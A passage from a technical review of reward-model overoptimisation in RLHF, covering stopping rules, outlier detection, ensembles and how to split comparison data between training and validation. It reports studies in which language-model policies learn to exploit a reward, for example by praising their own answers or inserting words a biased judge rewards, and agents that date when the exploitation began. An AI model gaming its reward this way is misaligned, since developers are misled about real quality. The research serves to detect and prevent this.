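| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
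| Stop after two falls in the test score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

Training loss is a poor stopping signal because it levels off at about the same time in healthy and reward-hacking jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point saves the most compute, but only because it also cuts off all the healthy RLHF jobs.

A rule that stops every RLHF job should have a false-positive rate of 100% among healthy RLHF jobs, not 64.5%. The lower figure makes sense if the calculation also counts other kinds of fine-tuning, which this rule never stops. If so, the two-fall rule's rate among healthy RLHF jobs is about 2.3%, which is still low.

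Noise makes the rule less accurate. When the standard deviation of the noise in each test score was 0.05, precision was 91% and recall 89%. At 0.12, precision was 81% and recall 70%. Accuracy also depends on how many falls the rule requires before it stops a job. Requiring one fall stopped 127 jobs on average, although only about 92 were hacking. Requiring three stopped 57, so it missed more than a third of the hacking jobs, and requiring four stopped only two.

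Evaluating more often probably helps less than the compute savings suggest. Scoring every 5% of a job instead of every 15% raised the compute saved from 10% to 24%, but the developers give no false-positive rate for the 5% interval. Stopping all RLHF jobs at 65% of their length saved 31.7%, and about 57% of those jobs were hacking. Stopping only the hacking jobs at that point, which is also where they peaked on average, would have saved about 18%. The 24% saving suggests that the rule also stopped many healthy jobs.

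The simulation tests the stopping rule but not a validator, because its test score is true quality plus random noise, with no shared error to hide a decline. The simulated healthy jobs also keep improving to the end, whereas gold reward in the runs by Wang and colleagues levelled off. If six evaluations fell on a plateau, the rule would have a 52% chance of stopping the job. The developers don't report how much quality the chosen checkpoints lost, and they say the main validation still missing is a test on logs from real training runs.

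### Stopping on outliers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes stopping when too many responses look unlike those of the starting policy. The method relies on a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, typically 128 or 256 of them. This model is trained to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

Let $s$ be the compressed form of a response, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the starting policy's responses in the same form. The squared Mahalanobis distance,

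$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu),$$

measures how unusual the response is, giving more weight to differences in directions where the starting responses vary little. If the starting responses have a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a known distribution (chi-squared), which gives the probability that a starting response would be at least as far from the mean. The statistic used for stopping is the share of the policy's responses for which this probability is below 1%. It should be about 1% at the start of training, and in ordinary runs it stayed low for a while and then rose sharply.

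The researchers tested early stopping on a policy built on Llama 2 7B, using an ordinary reward model, and had GPT-4 judge the results on two sets of prompts. Stopping on the outlier statistic gave a clearly higher win rate than ordinary training. It also beat training with a KL penalty, even though the researchers had tuned the penalty's strength. They don't say what share of outliers triggered the stop, so other developers would have to find their own threshold.

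This is some of the most direct evidence that a second reward model can improve a stopping decision, although the decision didn't use that model's own score. Both reward models learned from the same data, so the method didn't require a separate set of comparisons. The researchers found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, so the method needs the special reward model.

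Unusual responses aren't necessarily bad, so the researchers had GPT-4 check whether the outliers were hacked responses by looking for severe repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance. The rule could still miss a policy that learned to state falsehoods in an ordinary style, since few of its responses might be outliers. It could also stop training too soon if the policy learned a much better way of answering that produced many outliers. A KL budget has the same weakness.

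### Finding a known onset

In a real run, it is hard to tell when a policy began to exploit its reward, which makes it hard to score a detector. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with CHERRL, a training environment with a known fault in the judging. One judge scores each response against a rubric. A second checks for a specific feature, such as certain words or a sentence praising the response itself, and adds 0.5 to the reward if the feature is present.

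The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of four such biases on two datasets, one of instructions and one of medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. They dated the onset of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus from the second judge and the share of high-scoring responses with the rewarded feature were both above their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

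Detectors then had to find the onset of exploitation from logs of the prompts, responses and total rewards, without seeing the two judges' separate scores. The best was a language-model agent that could compare checkpoints, run its own analyses and narrow down the search. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also detected it in all six, with average errors between 33 and 70 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, failed to detect it in all three medical runs. In the other three runs, its average error was 72 steps, and showing it the rewards didn't make it more accurate.

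These detectors worked on finished runs, so they could use the policy's final behavior to search for where that behavior started. A stopping rule has to work during the run, when the evidence is still incomplete. The study therefore shows that such agents can help a developer choose a checkpoint afterwards, but not that they would stop a run in time.

The onset of exploitation may not be the best place to stop either, because detecting exploitation doesn't show how much damage it is doing. On a medical benchmark, the starting policy scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. Policies that learned to exploit a bias towards certain words or a reassuring tone finished at 44.4 and 43.2 respectively, slightly above where they started. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

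Exploitation of the judge's bias began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, although the policy was the same each time. It began sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. On the instruction data, for example, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and exploitation began at step 478. A step limit tuned for one judge could therefore be badly wrong for another.

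CHERRL also shows a gap limit under the most favorable conditions. The judge without the bonus is effectively a validator that lacks exactly one of the training reward's errors, so the gap between the two judges' scores measures that error directly. But both judges use the same Qwen model, so the gap doesn't include any bias in that model's ordinary rubric scores.

### Putting the second model into the reward

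Instead of using a second reward model to decide when to stop, a developer can train the policy against both. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this in 2023 with five reward models, $R_1$ to $R_5$, and three ways of combining their scores:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i).$$

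An invented example shows the difference. Only the first reward model overrates the second response, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

The mean gives the exploit a higher reward than the good answer, but the two cautious formulas don't. If all five models scored the exploit 3, every formula would give it the higher reward.

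The experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some of them, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. All five reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n sampling, the two cautious formulas showed no overoptimisation even at $n = 12{,}500$, but the mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. All three improved final gold reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

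With PPO, the cautious formulas reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, this took a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced the gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that some policies trained on averaged scores still declined, which fits the evidence here that averaging alone isn't enough.

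These comparisons don't settle whether an ensemble is better than early stopping. They measure gold reward at the end of optimisation, when a policy trained against a single reward model may already be past its peak gold reward. A good stopping rule would have recovered part of the difference between the single model and the ensemble.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2024) instead limits how far the policy can raise each score. It considers rewards that combine several reward models, each covering a different aspect of quality. Each model has a point beyond which higher scores go with worse evaluations, and that point depends on how the models correlate. The method trains the policy to reach these points without passing them. It adjusts the weight on each reward model during training, so a score that exceeds its limit loses influence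 while others can still improve.

Constraining each part of the reward separately is like giving each part its own stopping point. This suits cases like the one Bai and colleagues encountered, where no single checkpoint was right for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But finding the limits requires some measure of true quality, so this method still needs a trustworthy evaluation.

### What the developer gives up

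Changing the reward can produce better checkpoints than any stopping rule could select from the original run, as it did for Ono and colleagues. But once the policy trains against a validator, the validator's score is no longer an independent check.

The normal model shows the size of this effect. Suppose again that gold reward has a variance of 1, while shared error and each model's independent error have variances of 0.5. If the reward is the training score $T$ alone and it rises by 2, gold reward rises by 1 and the validation score $V$ by 1.5. Now let the reward be the average of the two scores:

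$$A = \frac{T+V}{2} = G + S + \frac{E_T+E_V}{2}.$$

Averaging halves the variance of the independent error to 0.25, so the total variance of $A$ is 1.75. When $A$ rises by 2, gold reward rises by $2 \times 1/1.75$, or about 1.14. With equally strong selection, averaging gives about 7% more gold reward than using $T$ alone.

But $V$ now rises by the full 2, so the gap between the reward and the validation score disappears. A developer who still used $V$ as a validator would conclude that all of the gain was real, when only 57% of it was. The score from a third reward model trained on fresh comparisons would rise by about 1.71, revealing the remaining independent error but not the shared error. Selecting a checkpoint by $V$ reduces its usefulness as a validator much less than training on $V$ does, because a single choice applies far less optimization pressure.

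The same trade-off appears with the outlier statistic. When the Mahalanobis distance was also used as a penalty during training, the share of outliers stayed low throughout. That alone is weak evidence of success, because the penalty pushes the policy to avoid outliers whether or not its answers improve. Comparisons judged by GPT-4, which hadn't contributed to the reward, are better evidence. With Llama 2 7B, the policy trained with the penalty beat the one trained without it on 39% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 16%, with ties on the rest. On helpfulness prompts, the result was much closer, at 28% to 24%.

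A developer can combine the two approaches by training the policy against several reward models and using a held-out one to choose the checkpoint. The ensemble in the 2023 experiments needed no extra comparisons, because its members differed only in their seeds. The held-out model, however, benefits from being trained on separate comparisons.

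## Dividing a limited budget of comparisons

Comparisons used to train a validator are unavailable to the training reward model. A developer with 100,000 comparisons can easily spare some, but one with 3,000 may end up with two poor reward models instead of one decent one. The right division depends on how quickly gold reward rises as the training reward model gets more data, and on how many comparisons a validator needs to choose a good checkpoint.

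### How much gold reward the data can support

There is better evidence about the training reward model's needs than about the validator's. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, three researchers at MIT derive and test a law for the best gold reward that a preference dataset can support. The gain over the starting policy grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

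where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget in nats. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, a larger KL budget adds nothing. More comparisons still help, but very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 3.03 to 3.39, or 12%.

The derivation uses a toy model with a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of these responses is suitable. The dataset records which response in each of $M$ pairs has the higher gold reward, and the pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The starting policy picks among suitable responses without regard to reward, so its expected reward is the mean of the distribution.

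The KL budget limits how far a policy can improve on blind choice. For a policy within $K$ nats of the starting one, and for any positive number $t$, a standard inequality gives

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data impose a limit of their own. $M$ comparisons mention at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected reward stays average. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum of $N$ such draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Together the two limits give

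$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, the researchers compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, ranking them completely with about $M$ comparisons. For example, 10,000 comparisons are enough to rank 141 responses. The policy draws about $e^K$ suitable responses at random from the ranked ones and picks the highest, which uses at most $K$ nats. Its gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. This floor and the ceiling differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$ when both budgets are large, because $\log\sqrt{M}$ is half of $\log M$. The same law holds with noisy labels, because with enough comparisons each response's share of wins puts it close to its true rank.

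This model can't explain overoptimisation, though. Its proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so the proxy's average score is always right and a larger KL budget never lowers gold reward. The model explains why gains run out, but because they never reverse, a validator would have no decline to detect.

### Testing the law

The experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues but use newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the gold scores. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, which made 300 pairs per prompt. Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

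For every dataset size, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$, and then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks. Here is the $R^2$ for each choice of $f$ in a selection of the fits:

| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
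| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels differed from the exact ones in 33.6% of cases. Reweighting gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy score. The reweighted responses approximate the policy that RL with a KL penalty would ideally reach.

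The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they don't clearly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The law also held even though real gold scores weren't normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side on all four prompts the researchers examined.

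None of these experiments trained a policy with RL, which the researchers list as future work. Best-of-n sampling and reweighting choose from responses that the starting policy already writes, whereas a policy trained with RL can start to write text that no reward model was trained on.

### The price of holding data back

If gold reward were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, holding out a fraction $h$ of the comparisons would lose this share of the gain:

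$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\log\big((1-h)M\big)}{\log M}}.$$

At $M = 100{,}000$, holding out 10% of the comparisons would reduce peak gold reward by about 0.5%, and holding out half would reduce it by about 3%. At $M = 10{,}000$, the losses would be about 0.6% and 4%. These figures cover only the loss from training a weaker reward model on fewer comparisons, because the law describes peak gold reward and the researchers used the gold model to locate the peak. Any loss from stopping away from the peak would be additional.

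These loss estimates are probably too low. The fitted curves have a constant term $a$, and the paper doesn't give its value. If $a$ is negative, the gain is smaller, so the same absolute loss is a larger share of it. For example, if 600 comparisons supported half the gain that 300,000 do, splitting 10,000 comparisons in half would lose 7.6% of the gain, about twice the estimate.

The synthetic experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest a larger loss from shrinking the dataset than $\sqrt{\log M}$ implies. Between 5,000 and 80,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 15%, but the gold gain as a share of the proxy gain rose by 43% in their best-of-n tests. The earlier estimate from their data put the loss from halving the dataset at 5% to 11%.

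The effect of splitting the data may also depend on how many prompts it covers. The MIT researchers enlarged their datasets by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 10,000 covered about 33. With one comparison per prompt, half of a 10,000-comparison dataset would still cover 5,000 prompts. Halving that dataset might therefore do less harm than halving one with 33 prompts, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

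### How much the validator needs

Holding out 10% of 10,000 comparisons gives the validator 1,000, fewer than the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed before they learned much. Taking so little data from the training reward model may therefore produce a nearly useless validator.

A rough calculation shows how the two needs trade off. Call the number of held-out comparisons $H$. On the RL curve fitted by Gao and colleagues, stopping at $e^u$ times the best distance loses a share of about $u^2/2$ of peak gold reward when $u$ is small. Random error in the validator's peak should shrink as $1/\sqrt{H}$, as sampling errors usually do, which makes the average stopping loss roughly $c/H$ for some constant $c$. Nobody has measured $c$. Suppose that a validator trained on 1,000 comparisons loses 5% of the gain on average, so that $c = 50$:

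| Comparisons | Share held out | Loss from weaker training reward model | Stopping loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

For small holdouts, the total is lowest at about

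$$H = \sqrt{2cM\log M}.$$

The best $H$, the number of comparisons reserved for the validator, is roughly 3,000 out of 10,000 and 11,000 out of 100,000, so the validator's share should fall as the dataset grows. If losing training data does twice as much harm as assumed, the best $H$ is about 30% lower.

With only 1,000 comparisons in total, even splitting them equally between the two reward models would result in a stopping loss of about 10%, in addition to a 5% loss in training. The outcome could be much worse if neither reward model learns anything.

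By this estimate, a holdout often isn't worthwhile when runs level off. The Qwen policies that Wang and colleagues trained against a Qwen proxy lost only 2% to 3% of their gain after the peak. Holding out a tenth of 100,000 comparisons would lose less than that, but every split of 10,000 would lose more. Any split in the table would be worthwhile for a run whose gold reward collapses.

The calculation leaves out shared error, which adds a stopping loss that no value of $H$ reduces. A developer who suspects shared error is the larger problem should hold out fewer comparisons and spend the effort on different labellers or human checks.

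### Older results on the size of a split

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, describe it as a balance between the accuracy of the model and the uncertainty in measuring that accuracy. They note that researchers usually choose the split by convention, such as 80/20.

In the 1990s, Amari, Murata and colleagues derived an exact answer for early stopping in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*. They assumed that a "teacher" network generates the examples, that a "student" network with $m$ parameters can match it perfectly, and that the number of examples $t$ is very large compared with $m$. Late in training, the student's parameters move in a straight line towards the values that best fit the training examples. The teacher's parameters lie close to that endpoint, and stopping early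 helps only if the path passes nearer to them before reaching it.

Stopping early rarely helps much. Half the time, the training path approaches its endpoint from the side away from the teacher, so the endpoint is the closest it gets to the teacher. In the other half, with many parameters, the path runs almost at right angles to the line between the endpoint and the teacher, so it passes hardly any closer than the endpoint. Even the best stopping time helps only as much as removing half a parameter from $m$.

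When the developer has to find the stopping time with held-out examples, using a share $r$ for training gives an average excess error of

$$\frac{2m-1}{4rt} + \frac{1}{4(1-r)t}.$$

The best share of examples to hold out is about $1/\sqrt{2m}$ when the number of parameters $m$ is large, which is 7% for 100 parameters. Even with that split, the student's excess error is about 14% higher than if it had trained to the end on every example.

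Simulations of a network with 108 parameters agreed with the theory when there were more than 30 examples per parameter (about 3,200 in all). With fewer examples, early stopping helped a great deal. A longer account, *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (1997), adds that results in this middle range were similar whatever share of the examples was held out, though small holdouts gave more variable results when examples were few. It also notes that Guyon reached the same scaling by a different route in a 1996 preprint, where the best held-out share shrinks with the square root of the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is.

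The formula gives absurd answers for reward models if $m$ counts every parameter. With a billion parameters, the best share to hold out would be about 0.002%, which is less than one comparison from a budget of 10,000. Fine-tuning a pretrained model presumably adjusts it in far fewer independent ways than it has parameters, but nobody knows how many. Even with an effective $m$ of 1,000, the best share would be about 2%, or 220 comparisons.

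A more basic difference is that the held-out examples in this theory measure the student's error directly, which a few hundred can do fairly well, whereas held-out comparisons in RLHF must first be used to train a second reward model, which takes many more. The best share in the theory also doesn't depend on $t$, because the errors from losing training examples and from having few validation examples both shrink as $1/t$. If gold reward really grows as slowly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, the reward lost by holding out a given share barely falls as the dataset grows, while the stopping loss in the rough calculation above still shrinks in inverse proportion to the dataset's size, so the calculation favours a smaller share for larger datasets.

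One piece of the older advice probably does carry over. Amari and colleagues warn against a single fixed split when examples are scarce relative to parameters, because it wastes information. They recommend regularisation or k-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once as the validation set.

### Using every comparison twice

Cross-fitting would let a developer use every comparison for training in one RL run and for validation in another. The developer splits the comparisons into halves A and B and trains a reward model on each. In one run, the policy trains against model A while model B scores the checkpoints. In a separate run, the models swap roles. The developer can use each run's validation curve to estimate the KL divergence at which to stop.

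Splitting the data into five parts would work better for a small dataset. Each of five runs would use a reward model trained on four parts and a validator trained on the remaining one. With 10,000 comparisons, each validator would have 2,000, and with the same invented $c$ as before, the stopping loss from a single validator would be 2.5%. Averaging the five estimates of the stopping point could reduce the loss to about 0.5% if their errors were independent, but they wouldn't be entirely independent because the five training reward models share most of their data.

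This takes five RL runs, which is a lot of compute for a better estimate of one number. It also produces five policies with no obvious way to choose among them, since each had a different validator.

After either cross-fitting or an ordinary split, the natural final step is to train a new reward model on all the comparisons and run RL once more, stopping at the KL divergence selected using the validator. KL divergence is a better guide here than the step number or the reward, because the new reward model may move the policy at a different speed and score on a different scale.

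The old stopping point is probably a little early for the new run. Gao and colleagues found that more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, although they couldn't fit a simple formula to how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change with dataset size. With the invented constants from earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold reward peaks at 106 nats. If the extra data lowered $\beta$ to 0.28, the peak would move to 171 nats. Stopping at 106 nats would still give 98% of the gold reward at the new peak, so stopping at the old KL divergence loses little unless the two reward models differ a lot.

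Retraining can recover at most the gain lost to the holdout. If a 10% holdout loses 0.6% of the gain, another RL run to recover it is hardly worthwhile. Retraining is easier to justify after a half split, which loses 4% or more.

The larger drawback is that the final run has no independent check. The old validator can no longer provide one, because the new reward model was trained on the validator's comparisons, and the new model might have an exploitable fault that neither of the earlier ones had. Somebody should at least compare the final policy's responses with those of the checkpoint that the validator originally picked.

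### Labelling the checkpoints instead

A developer who can still commission labels has a more direct option, which is to have people compare responses from two checkpoints. The number of judgements needed to detect a true win rate $q$ is about

$$\frac{\big(1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}\big)^2}{(q-0.5)^2},$$

for an 80% chance of a result that is significant at the 5% level. A win rate of 55% takes about 780 judgements, and 52% takes about 4,900.

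These numbers make direct labelling look more expensive than it is, because choosing a checkpoint doesn't require proof that it is better. The developer only has to pick the one that wins more often:

| True win rate of the better checkpoint | Lead in Bradley-Terry points | Judgements for 80% power | Chance that 200 judgements favour it | Chance that 780 judgements favour it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
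| 60% | 0.41 | 190 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 780 | 92% | over 99% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 4,900 | 71% | 87% |

When 200 judgements favour the wrong checkpoint, it is usually because the two are nearly equal, in which case the mistake hardly matters.

If gold reward has a single peak, a few such tests can find it approximately. People first compare the checkpoints one-third and two-thirds of the way through the run. If the later one wins, the peak can't be in the first third, and if the earlier one wins, it can't be in the last. Three rounds narrow the search to about 30% of the run and take 600 judgements at 200 per round, or 2,340 at 780 per round. However, the run may have several peaks, and the tests get harder as the remaining checkpoints become more alike.

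The same number of labels could instead be used to train a validator, which can score all 60 checkpoints, and any later run, at almost no extra cost. But a validator trained on 1,000 comparisons may be barely better than chance, and it can share the training reward model's errors. People judging the actual responses don't share errors that come from how reward models generalise, such as overrating lists, but they may share some of the original labellers' tastes.

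The labels collected to compare checkpoints can also be used to train the next reward model, because they cover the kind of text it will have to score. Meta's developers used human comparisons of responses from successive versions of Llama 2 for both purposes.

None of this helps a developer who has only a fixed dataset from somebody else. The existing labels can train a validator, but they don't include people's judgements of new responses. A sensible compromise for a developer with a modest labelling budget is to use a validator to shortlist two or three checkpoints, then pay people to choose among them.

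### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Collecting the comparisons in several rounds changes the problem more than any way of splitting them does. After each round, the developer retrains the reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's responses and then trains the policy again.

Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, every round adds

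$$\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big),$$

and the rounds sum to

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Using $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward of a single run over the same total distance $d$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10.3$, two rounds would raise gold reward from 3.1 to 5.2. The part of the gap between proxy and gold reward that affects $\alpha$ would stay the same.

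The estimate assumes that distances add up across rounds and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant. The coefficients are unlikely to stay constant under a fixed labelling budget, because the first reward model would have only $1/k$ of the comparisons. In the example, however, $\beta$ could rise from 0.3 to about 0.43 in both rounds before a second round stopped being an advantage.

The formula also implies that a developer could multiply peak gold reward by $k$ by running $k$ rounds and stopping each at its own peak. Gao and colleagues didn't test this result, and they expect it to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds.

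*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used four rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, most of the proxy reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels. Gold reward improved most over the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from its original supervised version. Averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from successive rounds worked less well with the small proxies, although averaging scores worked nearly as well when the proxies had 160 million parameters.

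How recent the comparisons are seems to matter, as well as how many there are. In some runs, each reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the dataset was no larger in the fourth round than in the first, but the policies did much better. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, while in the fourth it stayed positive. This is good evidence for collecting new comparisons on the policy's own responses, but the experiment didn't test whether four rounds of 1,000 beat a single round of 4,000.

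With repeated rounds, the harm from a badly timed stop depends on where each round starts. When the policy restarted from its supervised version each time, damage from one round didn't carry over to the next. When it continued from the previous round's policy, it often couldn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Early stopping is therefore much more important for a developer who continues training the same policy, as the researchers point out.

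Rounds also let the developer validate without permanently holding out any data. After a run, the developer can collect the next batch of comparisons from several of the run's checkpoints, use them to choose a checkpoint, and only then add them to the reward model's training data. They are an independent check because the reward model used in the run wasn't trained on them. The last run is an exception because no later reward model will be trained on its labels, so the developer has to buy them just for validation.

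The table below shows how a developer might use budgets of different sizes. The sizes are approximate, and a stronger base model probably lowers the first threshold.

| Comparisons available | Reasonable use | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | Train one reward model on all of them, set a cautious KL limit, and pay for about 200 human judgements per pair of checkpoints | Reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons (Gao and colleagues) | A split would leave too little for either reward model |
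| About 10,000 | Hold out a quarter to a third if runs tend to collapse, then consider retraining on everything; skip the holdout if they level off | Peak best-of-n reward grows about as slowly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*) | The best share, the 2% or higher price in training, and the safety of reusing the KL divergence |
| About 100,000 | Hold out about a tenth and keep the chosen checkpoint without retraining | The same growth law; a half split of about 140,000 comparisons showed a gap between two reward models (Bai and colleagues) | A total loss of about 1%, if shared error is small |
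| Any number, with labelling still under way | Collect in about three rounds, keep all the data, and use each new batch to choose a checkpoint before training on it | Gold reward rose over several rounds, and keeping all the data worked best (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*) | That rounds beat one batch of the same total size, and that each batch is large enough to choose a checkpoint |
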